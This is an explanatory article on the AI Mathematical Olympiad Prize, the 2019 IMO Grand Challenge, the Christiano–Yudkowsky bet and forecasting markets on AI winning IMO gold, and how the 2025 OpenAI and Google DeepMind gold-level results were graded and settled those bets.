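# The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize and the bets on when AI would win IMO gold

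## What counts as an AI winning IMO gold, and what does the AIMO Prize pay for?

The Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) is a $10 million fund that the London trading firm XTX Markets set up in November 2023. Half of the money is a grand prize for the first publicly shared AI model to perform at the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Researchers had already been arguing about that target for years. In 2019, a group around the proof-checking language Lean had set an "IMO Grand Challenge" with no prize money, and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had later given public odds on when a machine would meet it. Closed models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level in July 2025, and an openly released system did so in 2026. Whether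 a result counts as "an AI winning IMO gold" depends on whose terms one uses, because they differ considerably.

### The contest and its moving cutoff

Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, with seven countries taking part. More than 110 now send teams of up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university, according to the IMO's introduction to the contest. Everyone works alone on the same six problems, three a day on two consecutive days, with four and a half hours each day and no calculator. The organisers try to order each day's problems from easiest to hardest, so Problems 3 and 6 are usually the ones that almost nobody solves. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

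Contestants write natural-language proofs, or arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, and people mark them. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, a team's own leaders and coordinators supplied by the host country read each script separately against an agreed marking scheme, then meet to agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7. If they cannot agree, the dispute can ultimately go to the Jury, which consists of the team leaders. An incomplete argument can earn a little credit. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that a correct final answer without a proof gets at most 1 point.

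There is no fixed score for gold. The Jury chooses the medal boundaries after the marking, and the regulations limit its choice only loosely. At most half of the contestants should get a medal, unless two thirds of the Jury agree to more, and golds, silvers and bronzes should be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about the top twelfth of contestants get gold. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reports that since 2015 the leaders have voted using charts that show how many medals each option would produce but hide the scores, so that nobody can easily vote for the boundary that suits their own students. The Jury still has some discretion. In 2024 it gave 58 golds, while several of the mechanical rules Myers tested would have set a higher boundary and given 46.

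A machine that solves each problem completely or not at all scores 28 points if it solves four. That would have won gold in 2017, when the cutoff was 25, and in 2021, when it was 24, but not in 2024, when it was 29. The 2025 cutoff of 35 in practice required five complete proofs, because few contestants can get seven points of partial credit on the two problems they failed to solve. In the IMO's *Results* for 2000 to 2025, 28 points were enough for gold in seven of the 26 years and exactly one point short in six others. The extreme case is 1987, when the cutoff was 42 and only a perfect paper won gold.

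Two British students' scores show how small the difference between silver and gold can be. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists one student with full marks on Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and nothing on the other two, for 28 points and a silver medal. Its *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists another student with full marks on the same four problems and one point on Problem 6, which earned gold because the cutoff was back at 29.

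At the 2024 contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems for 28 points, one short of gold (Google DeepMind, 2025). Myers, twice an IMO gold medallist, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers marked the solutions under the IMO's own scoring rules (Google DeepMind, 2024). One point of partial credit would have raised the result to gold without adding much to what was known about the system.

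### The Grand Challenge of 2019

In *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019), Leonardo de Moura announced the challenge on the Lean community's chat server on 7 September. De Moura, then at Microsoft, had launched Lean, a proof assistant, in 2013. A user writes definitions, statements and proofs in something like a programming language, and a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A proof in this form is called a formal proof. De Moura's colleague Daniel Selsam created the challenge, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was on its committee. When somebody asked whether there was a reward, de Moura offered glory and "AI legend status".

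The IMO Grand Challenge's organisers labelled its rules a preliminary proposal. The AI would receive each problem as a statement in Lean and have to return a Lean proof that the kernel could check within 10 minutes. It would have 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, the same as human contestants, with no other limit on computing power and no internet access. There would be no partial credit. The system also had to be open-source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the IMO. To win, it needed a score that would earn a human contestant a gold medal.

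If every proof scores 0 or 7, an AI's total is always a multiple of 7, so a gold cutoff of 29 becomes 35. In 2024 or 2026, an AI would therefore have needed to solve five problems, while a student could win gold with four and a little partial credit. The early release requirement excluded secret systems and stopped developers from adjusting a system after seeing the problems. The rule on computing power was more lenient and would have allowed a company to run a warehouse of machines for four and a half hours.

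The stated reason for insisting on formal proof was to remove ambiguity about scoring. In January 2023, Jason Rute, a regular in the Lean community's discussions, described a further premise in the thread that Kevin Lacker (2020) opened as *Current status?*. The premise was that a computer would need formal proof to do well at the IMO, and that people would need it to trust the result. Large language models were already weakening that premise. Rute had been 99% sure that the first computer solutions would be formal, but Google's language model Minerva had lowered that to 80%. Johan Commelin thought ChatGPT strengthened the case for formal proof, because it was "way too good at bullshitting" for its proofs to be believed without a machine check.

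Selsam had changed his mind more than either of them. In 2019, by Rute's account, he thought a natural-language solution so remote that he promised to resign if one appeared. By 2023 he was calling formal proof "the underdog", and he joked that he had resigned, having just got a new job. He argued that formal methods needed a lot of hard human work that few people had reason to do, while natural-language models improved simply as companies made them bigger, and would eventually solve the IMO as a side effect. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems that reached gold level in July 2025 wrote their solutions in ordinary prose.

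Formal proof also had a practical problem that the Lean community never fully solved. In many IMO problems, contestants must determine all numbers with a certain property, rather than prove a given statement. If such a problem is stated naively in Lean, "the set of all numbers with this property" is a correct but worthless answer. This is obviously cheating, but it is surprisingly hard to write a rule that excludes it. One proposal was to have a human check the answer and the computer check the proof. Another was to list, for each problem, the operations that an answer may use. Buzzard pointed out that two of the three problems on the first day of IMO 2023 were of this kind, and he thought it simpler to ask for a solution in natural language.

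The Grand Challenge never really started as a contest. In Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*, de Moura guessed that an entry in the 2020 IMO would "probably get a zero". By January 2023 Buzzard, still on the committee, believed that the challenge was no longer active. Its rules survived, and the terms of the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky came from them.

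### The AIMO Prize

XTX Markets, which Alex Gerko founded, uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments (XTX Markets). It also gives heavily to mathematics education and was the main sponsor of the IMO in 2019, 2024 and 2025. It launched its AI fund on 27 November 2023 (AIMO Prize, *Updates*). The fund offers $5 million for the grand prize and up to $5 million for a series of progress prizes (XTX Markets, *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*).

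In the AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, the organisers say they want to spur the open development of models that can reason mathematically, and suggest that the prize could be "a new Turing Test". They also say that an IMO gold medallist is 50 times more likely to later win a Fields Medal than the average person with a Cambridge doctorate. This is weak evidence about machines, because the link between olympiad talent and research talent in teenagers need not hold for a program trained on olympiad problems.

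Members of the advisory committee made a more modest case. In *Loh Appointed to Advisory Committee of $10M AIMO Prize*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University, Opdyke quotes Gowers as saying that machine learning still lagged at tasks with many steps of reasoning. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, valued the prize as a benchmark for comparing different strategies at a technical level.

The AIMO Prize (2024) announced the first five members of its committee in February 2024: Gowers; Tao; Po-Shen Loh, who had coached the US team for a decade; Dan Roberts, an AI researcher; and Geoff Smith, a former president of the IMO. In April XTX Markets (2024) completed the committee with Buzzard and de Moura, both from the Grand Challenge, and D. Sculley, Lester Mackey and Peter J. Liu from machine learning. The committee's job was to advise on protocols and design the competitions. The prize shares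 members with the Grand Challenge but has no formal tie to it or to the IMO.

The AIMO Prize's organisers proposed three design principles. Models must take in the problems in the same form as human contestants and produce human-readable solutions that an expert panel can grade by standard Olympiad criteria. The grand prize goes to a performance equivalent to IMO gold in an AIMO-approved competition. Entrants must have followed the prize's public sharing protocol by the time of the award.

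At the IMO, the gold cutoff depends on how about 600 students score on the same six problems. If an approved competition uses new problems that no students have attempted, there are no student scores from which to set a cutoff, so the organisers have to judge what score is "equivalent" to gold.

The Lean community first noticed the turn to natural language. David Renshaw (2023), who opened the thread *AI Math Olympiad Prize* on launch day, called it a big difference from the Grand Challenge. Using natural language removes the "determine" problem, but it means that people have to check the proofs, and the thread soon turned to what that would involve. Miroslav Olšák did not look forward to reading 20 pages of machine-made geometry calculations. Myers answered that IMO coordinators already have to read such things when a student writes them, that one could pay the markers, and that the rules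 would need a length limit to keep out 1,000-page proofs.

In 2023 Myers listed the conditions for a fair test: new problems, with the system finished before they appear; marking criteria that outsiders can verify; a public declaration of entry in advance, so that developers cannot announce only their successes; and, for formal entries, independent agreement on the problem statements. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a few weeks before that year's IMO, Myers added conditions for natural-language proofs. The markers should be coordinators who had graded students on the same problems, and the system should choose which attempt to submit. If a model writes 100 attempts and its developers pick the best one, the developers supply part of the mathematical judgement.

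### Gold without a prize

On the day of the launch, Rute also suggested that a technology company might build a system that wins gold and publish it in *Nature*, but fail to meet the sharing condition because some of the parts were proprietary. Other teams would then spend the next year rushing to reproduce the result in public. Renshaw replied that this "sounds like a good outcome to me". Something close to the first part of this scenario happened in July 2025, when closed models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in the ordinary sense but could not earn the grand prize without public release. Rute also worried that so much money would make teams stop sharing partial results. Buzzard had heard from people at DeepMind that this was already happening, regardless of the prize.

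The AIMO Prize also requires teams to share their work, but Rute complained at the launch that nobody had said what the sharing protocol was. According to the AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*, winners of the first intermediate competition, in 2024, had to publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters. That is much more than releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download but whose training data and code may stay private. However, a team that starts from somebody else's open-weight model can publish everything it did without knowing what went into that model. Knowing that requires a fully open model, released with its parameters, training data and training code. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest limited to fully open models, with six IMO-style problems and expert grading of the proofs.

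The Grand Challenge also required entrants to release their system before the IMO began, whereas competitors for the AIMO grand prize can keep theirs private through the competition and share it before the award.

| | IMO Grand Challenge (2019) | AIMO grand prize (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open-source, reproducible, public before the first day of the IMO | Shared under the AIMO protocol by the time of the award |
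| Proof format | Formal proof in Lean | Human-readable proof in natural language |
| Time limit | 4.5 hours for each set of three problems | None in the design principles |
| Partial credit | No | Yes, by standard Olympiad criteria |
| Who judges | Lean's kernel | A panel of human experts |

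## Who expected gold by 2025, and why did they disagree?

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expected an AI to win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, so they disagreed about how unlikely it was. Their bet came out of a larger argument about whether AI would advance gradually or abruptly, and the IMO was one of the few near-term tests they could find.

### The argument behind the bet

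In a September 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay. Christiano held that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build very powerful AI, and the world will already be changing fast by then. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

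Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. In his main scenario, the economy grows at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

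This is hard to bet on because nobody could collect their winnings if the world ended. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the economy doubling in four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on growth, but he saw no satisfying way to pay Yudkowsky before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

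Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about theorem proving, where Yudkowsky expected a surprise sooner. In an exchange in November 2021, Yudkowsky said he suspected that the field was missing one idea, as computer Go had been before AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search. He would not be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and a win at the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so he had no trend to extrapolate and relied on his sense of how hard the problems were. After more thought he raised his estimate to 2%, and then gave a little under 4% for a win by the end of 2025.

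A participant mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled that chance to "at least 16%", adding that he had not yet looked into it. He also doubted that anyone can reliably rule out an achievement in AI more than two years ahead. He had once asked a group of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that definitely could not be done in two years. The only answer was Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, and machines solved them in the third year. Christiano replied that how far ahead one can rule things out depends on how good a trend one has, and that four years still seemed short to him.

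### The terms and the stakes

In February 2022, OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved a number of school competition problems, including two from the IMO. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) then recorded both predictions. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI would win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be made before the contest and compete under the Grand Challenge's time limits and similar conditions. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests, which he defined in advance as Problem 6, or as Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. He put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20% and did not want either to count.

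Neither man cared about the Grand Challenge's rule that the system be open-source, which Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". But they worded the deadline differently. Yudkowsky spoke of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano wrote about an AI built before the contest. A system that first solved the 2025 problems that November would meet Yudkowsky's description but not Christiano's.

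Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, which Christiano measured in bits of credit. Each bit doubles one forecaster's weight relative to the other's. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold by 2025 a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. Yudkowsky gave the opposite outcome 84% and Christiano gave it 92%, so no gold would earn Christiano log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bit. An observer who initially trusted them equally would favour Yudkowsky 67:33 after a gold, but would favour Christiano only 52:48 after four contests without one.

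These stakes are lopsided but fair, because Christiano thought he would win 92% of the time. They are also small: by his own probabilities, each man could expect to gain only about 0.04 or 0.05 bit from a bet that might take four years to settle. Christiano wished they had a bigger portfolio of bets. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a doubling if AI won gold, and invited him to name a higher probability in advance, which would also increase Christiano's gain if it did not, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%.

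One reader objected that even a doubling was far too much, and would shift the weights by a factor of only about 1.05 after a gold, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano mostly agreed and moved his remark about doubling to a footnote. The formula correctly scores two forecasts, but people wanted to know which of two views of AI was right, and a forecast made after a few hours' thought about olympiad problems only roughly reflects either view.

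He still expected gold to change his views considerably. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would rise from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff" (an abrupt jump to very powerful AI) would rise from 30% to 50%, because he would take gold as evidence that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on gradual scaling. These are large shifts for a question that he also described as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. In the same post, he said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since theorem proving had never been one, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-point shift on takeoff.

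### Which problems a machine could solve

Christiano had been at the IMO in 2008, and his first estimates relied on his memory of it. Before settling on 8%, he went through the exams from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very impressive theorem prover taking each one. He thought gold was unlikely in four of the years and tough but possible in another four, and he could see it happening in 2011 and 2015. He raised his estimate for gold because he had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough, not because any AI had improved in the meantime.

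He thought a machine's chances depended on the type of problem. Some problems can be "bashed", which means grinding through algebra or cases instead of finding the idea that makes the solution short. Students rarely have time for this, but a computer can do a great deal of it. Geometry problems can often be rewritten as systems of polynomial equations. For an inequality in three variables, a program can try to write the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. Many functional equations (find every function with some property) and Diophantine equations (find the whole-number solutions) also looked fairly mechanical to him. Combinatorics problems tend to have a setting invented for the occasion, and he did not expect machines to solve the hard ones. He therefore thought a machine could win gold in a year with a low cutoff and the right mix of problems.

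Some readers thought this argument implied a probability much higher than 8%. One, who had won a silver medal in 2016 and later sat on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, worked through a typical paper. A program that solves polynomial systems would get 14 points from two geometry problems. An easy combinatorics problem, which the reader thought more likely than not to be within reach by 2024, would bring the total to 21, and one problem in algebra or number theory would bring it to 28, enough for gold in some years. The 2015 paper had two geometry problems that could be solved this way, an easy combinatorics problem, a Diophantine equation and a functional equation, so a specialised program might have scored 35 without coming close to solving the sixth problem. Christiano found this "quite plausible" for 2015, but thought some of the problems the machine needed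 would be out of reach in most years.

In a 2025 comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, he wrote that the problem types he had expected AI to solve are enough for gold in 10–20% of years. If an AI with exactly those abilities had entered all four contests, and the years were independent, it would have had a 34–59% chance of at least one gold. His 8% therefore makes sense only if he also doubted that anyone would build such a system in time. That doubt was about effort and money as much as mathematics, and he had suggested in 2021 that an early bronze might bring enough publicity to make a company continue to gold.

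The 4% for the hardest problem had a similar weakness. A reader pointed out that any program that could find the right sum of squares could prove Problem 3 from 2005 in one line. Christiano then estimated a 10% chance that one of the four designated problems would be an inequality of this kind, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it, which already gives 5%, more than the 4% for all types of problem.

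### What other forecasters expected

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the questions' subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Christiano's estimate was thus close to the experts' and well above the superforecasters'. By his arithmetic, ignoring differences in the wording of the questions, a gold gives him about 1.8 bits and Yudkowsky about 2.8 bits against the superforecasters.

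The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions and their views on existential risk. A correct near-term forecast was therefore little help in deciding whose long-term worries deserved more trust.

Forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on the platform Hypermind, where professional forecasters predicted AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had published, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had predicted about 52% for 2025.

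The result came out on the day the forecasts resolved, so they would have looked far better if it had come a day later. But a second forecast supports the view that the progress itself was surprising. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a prediction for 2026, and 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of that prediction. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind numbers aggressive, as had his doctoral student Alexander Wei, who guessed 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else too optimistic. Wei recalled this when he announced OpenAI's gold-level result, in a thread reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025).

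The surprise on MATH did not immediately change forecasts for the IMO. A reader of Steinhardt's review, who hoped that the mathematics profession would last at least another decade, noticed that the Metaculus date for gold had barely moved. By February 2025, however, the median on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026, about thirteen years earlier than the date quoted to Yudkowsky. That question requires an open-source system, so forecasters also had to guess whether the winning system would be open source. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) is about the AIMO grand prize, and at one point its forecasters gave 17% to 2025 and 32% to 2026.

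In early 2023, one member of the forum LessWrong did put gold above even odds, betting $500 at 1:1 against Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, that an AI would win it by 2026. The terms followed the Metaculus question but allowed closed systems, and the AI had to sit the most recent IMO. The bettor saw mathematics as the last fundamental ability in which people were still ahead. Others in the discussion answered that mathematics is unusually easy for machines to learn, because a computer can check a formal proof and the machine can practise against the checker, so gold might come from a system that was useless at most other things. They disagreed with the bettor about what gold would mean, but several of them also expected it fairly soon. The gold-level results of July 2025 came before the bet's deadline, and its terms allowed the closed systems that produced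 them.

### Silver in 2024

Google DeepMind's 28-point result in July 2024 closely matched Christiano's list of problem types. AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the kind of self-training DeepMind had used for board games, solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system with its own formal language for Euclidean geometry, solved Problem 4. The two unsolved problems, 3 and 5, were both combinatorics.

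People first translated the problems into Lean, but AlphaProof had to find any unknown value that a problem asked for. According to Gowers, it generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples, and tried to prove the few left. The published Lean statement of Problem 6 contained the answer because it was the version that AlphaProof had managed to prove. Some readers had wrongly suspected that the developers supplied the answer.

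Almost no students solved Problem 6, which is about functions with a certain property. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's proof as a long, tedious case analysis that applied the given property over and over. The proof was bashing at a very high level, and it looks like none of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. It would not have won Christiano's side prediction for Yudkowsky either, because Christiano's rule counted Problem 3 as the hardest when Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra.

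DeepMind's systems were further from meeting the terms of the bet than their one-point gap to gold suggests, because the bet allowed no partial credit. They also broke the time limit, taking up to three days on some problems. Epoch AI did not think the time was very important, since engineers can usually make a working system faster, but it mattered more to traders betting on the following year's contest.

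### The market before the 2025 contest

On Manifold, people trade mostly with play money, and a share's price serves as a probability. The site's market on the bet opened in February 2022, and its probability was far above both men's estimates from the start. One early trader pushed it down from 58% to 40% and called the trade a steal, but complained that the money would be locked up for years. This is a known weakness of long-running markets, because traders have little reason to correct a price when they could use the same money in a market that settles next month.

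After the 2024 silver, the price jumped twice, first by 20 points after an article that its publisher soon retracted, and then by 30, to about 69%. It was still near 70% that autumn. In February 2025 traders were buying at 91%, just after a paper reported that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the IMO since 2000. One trader on Manifold then realised that the same system had been used to win the silver, so the paper added little new information.

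By spring the price had fallen to 82%. Doubters on Manifold pointed out that AlphaProof could not do combinatorics, had arguably been lucky with Problem 6, and would have to cut days of computing to hours. Others worried about an unlucky mix of problems, or thought DeepMind might not bother with an expensive second attempt. Language models looked like a poor alternative. One trader cited a paper in which leading models scored under 5% on the USAMO, the American national olympiad. Another wondered whether the IMO's organisers would choose problems that are hard for machines.

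The bet's wording also left a gap. Solutions to IMO problems are online within a day or so, and the market ran to the end of the year, so a model tested in December could have learned the answers in training. The market would pay out if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success, and one trader refused to be more than 80% confident in anything that depended on how two people would judge such a case.

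Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. The reasoning was again about luck in which problems came up. Eight of the previous ten IMOs had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two as hard as those of 2024, so a system that could solve everything else would often solve five of the six problems. Epoch AI expected much less of general-purpose language models, the best of which could by then solve two of the six USAMO problems. It gave a 60% chance that at least one model would solve three problems at the IMO, and a 5% chance that one would solve Problem 3 or 6 or find a truly creative solution. On 12 July 2025, three days before the first exam, the price on Manifold was 45%.

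## Did the 2025 results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind settle the bets?

The 2025 results settled the main bet. Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold in time, and Manifold's market on the bet resolved to yes. Christiano's side prediction, that AI would probably not solve the hardest problem at any of the contests, held up. How much the results showed about AI is less clear, because the 2025 exam had an unusual mix of problems, and outsiders could check the proofs but not the systems that wrote them.

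### Two scores of 35

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei announced that an experimental OpenAI language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July for a version of its Gemini model. Each system got full credit for Problems 1 to 5 and no points for Problem 6. The gold cutoff was 35, so a score of 34 would have earned silver.

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Wei as saying that OpenAI's model had two 4.5-hour sessions, read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in natural language, without tools or internet access. Willison also notes that Google's model worked under the same limits. AlphaProof had not met these limits the year before.

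The two companies described their methods differently. OpenAI's Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", which means training a model by rewarding good answers and then letting it work longer on each problem. According to *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, thinking time went from seconds to hours. OpenAI staff said they had done very little work specific to the IMO, although one of them, Noam Brown, also said they had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data.

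Google was more open about how it prepared its model for the contest. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that the model explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them. Google had also trained it further on theorem-proving data, given it access to a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions.

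The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Google's proofs could go into a textbook with little editing, while OpenAI's sounded like an inexperienced speaker muttering reassurances to himself. IMO graders don't deduct marks for clumsy prose if the argument is complete.

### Who marked the proofs

OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade each proof independently, and a score became final once all three agreed. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria they used for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its score of 35 points.

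OpenAI's graders were at a disadvantage because they did not have the official marking scheme. Coordinators work from a scheme that exists before the exam, as Chen (2025), a coordinator in both years, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. Three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Myers had pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive that these schemes are not public, and that developers who wanted a proper assessment should already have been talking to the organisers. But a scheme matters most for incomplete solutions, where it sets how many points partial progress earns. OpenAI published its five proofs, and readers who worked through several of them found those complete.

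Google's marking also differed somewhat from the students' procedure. One coordinator complained online that representatives of AI companies had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot, without the usual discussion. The complaint did not name a company.

The IMO also vouched only for the proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", by which he meant the amount of computing power, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Luong and Lockhart's announcement ends with a similar caveat.

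### The early announcement

OpenAI published its result after the closing ceremony but before the closing party, which annoyed people at the IMO. Mikhail Samin, who led the public criticism, said that the companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing until 28 July. He also passed on a Problem 6 coordinator's impression that the Jury and coordinators found OpenAI's behaviour "rude and inappropriate".

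Brown replied that the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier, but only about a formal contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on natural language, and nobody offered it a natural-language alternative. Before announcing its result, OpenAI spoke to an IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and it did.

A rumour spread that Google had its result ready on the Friday but was waiting for its marketing department. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company had waited because the IMO's board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to be applauded before any announcement. The IMO gave Google permission to announce on 21 July. Harmonic, a start-up whose system writes formal proofs, waited until 28 July to make its announcement.

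Brown's and Samin's accounts are compatible. OpenAI kept the one promise it had made, but it did not meet the stricter agreement because it had not joined the companies that made that agreement. The more lasting consequence of its decision not to join was that no IMO coordinator officially marked its proofs.

### Tao's warning about test conditions

Terence Tao objected that testing conditions can change the result. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who gives students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, or lets them use computers and work together. The leader might also hint at promising approaches, submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody finds a solution. The students would still have written everything themselves, but a team that could not always reach bronze under normal rules might now reliably win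 gold. Tao said he was not talking about any single result and would not comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been public in advance.

Some of his examples clearly do not apply to July 2025, because neither company rewrote the problems or gave its model tools, and both kept to the time limit. But Google did give its model general tips, and the model pursued several ideas at once. Riehl similarly argues in Scientific American that a model writing many drafts and submitting the best one resembles a group of students who work separately and then choose among their solutions.

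OpenAI had not officially entered, so it could have kept quiet about a failure. This possibility of silent withdrawal is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to know how reliable these systems are. It matters much less for a bet on whether any AI would win gold, since one real success is enough however many failures stay hidden.

### Christiano's criteria

Shortly before the contest, Christiano said on Manifold that he would concede the bet if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. Some traders had wondered whether a new model's score on the 2024 paper might count, but he had already told them there that he would look only at 2025.

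An AI counted as built if the software was written, the computers existed and somebody had chosen which version would make the attempt. The company could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or try a hundred systems and report the one that won. Christiano promised the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made less than a week after the IMO, unless there were clear signs of such adjustments. Both announcements came within five days of the second exam, so both pass, though this relies partly on trusting the companies. Wei wrote that OpenAI had evaluated "our models" but did not say whether more than one had tried all the problems.

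The ban on partial credit, inherited from the IMO Grand Challenge, made no difference in 2025. The gold cutoff was 35 points, and both systems reached it with five complete proofs worth seven points each.

The system also had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours, though the bet, like the Grand Challenge, did not restrict computing power. If a company did not disclose the time and its system seemed to need enormous computing power, Christiano would assume that the system had run over. Both companies said they had met the limit. Harmonic's system also solved five problems, but it would probably have missed the time limit, because Scientific American reports that the systems writing formal proofs needed days.

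The AI had to submit a single proof for each problem, but it could write many candidates and choose which to submit. This rule allowed Google's parallel search, but would not have allowed a person to choose the best of a hundred full attempts. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) confirms that both companies' models had only one submission per problem.

Christiano was lenient about grading. He expected companies to grade their own work and would accept any conclusion that looked defensible, since he did not want to "quibble with 6 points vs 7 points". In 2025, that one point separated gold from silver. If the grading was seriously in doubt, he planned to settle the bet using his own estimate of the probability that the proofs would get full marks with a good team leader arguing for them. Google's result made this unnecessary, because IMO coordinators had given it all 35 points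 and the bet required only one AI to win gold.

The timing also avoided a dispute over the deadline, since the July results satisfied both men's wordings of it. Christiano wrote on Manifold that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 paper until December. He would not have loved a claim of victory from such a late attempt, but he did not think it would be crazy.

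### How the bet and the markets resolved

Manifold's price was 45% on 12 July. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that it jumped to 93% after Wei's announcement, but thought the result did not yet strictly meet the terms. A later commenter reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky does not seem to have confirmed this publicly, but he had little reason to contest a result in his favour.

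Some archived copies of the market's page have the label "resolved Dec 9", with the outcome "N/A". The label probably belongs to a separate version of the market, which Manifold had run for cash prizes and then closed. It can't refer to a cancellation in December 2025, because it was already on Manifold in April 2025, before the contest took place.

Another market, which used real money, had nearly the same title but used the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize to decide the outcome. Neither had declared a winner, and people were buying "yes" shares for a tenth of a cent. Someone who predicted the gold correctly but hadn't read the rules could have lost their whole stake.

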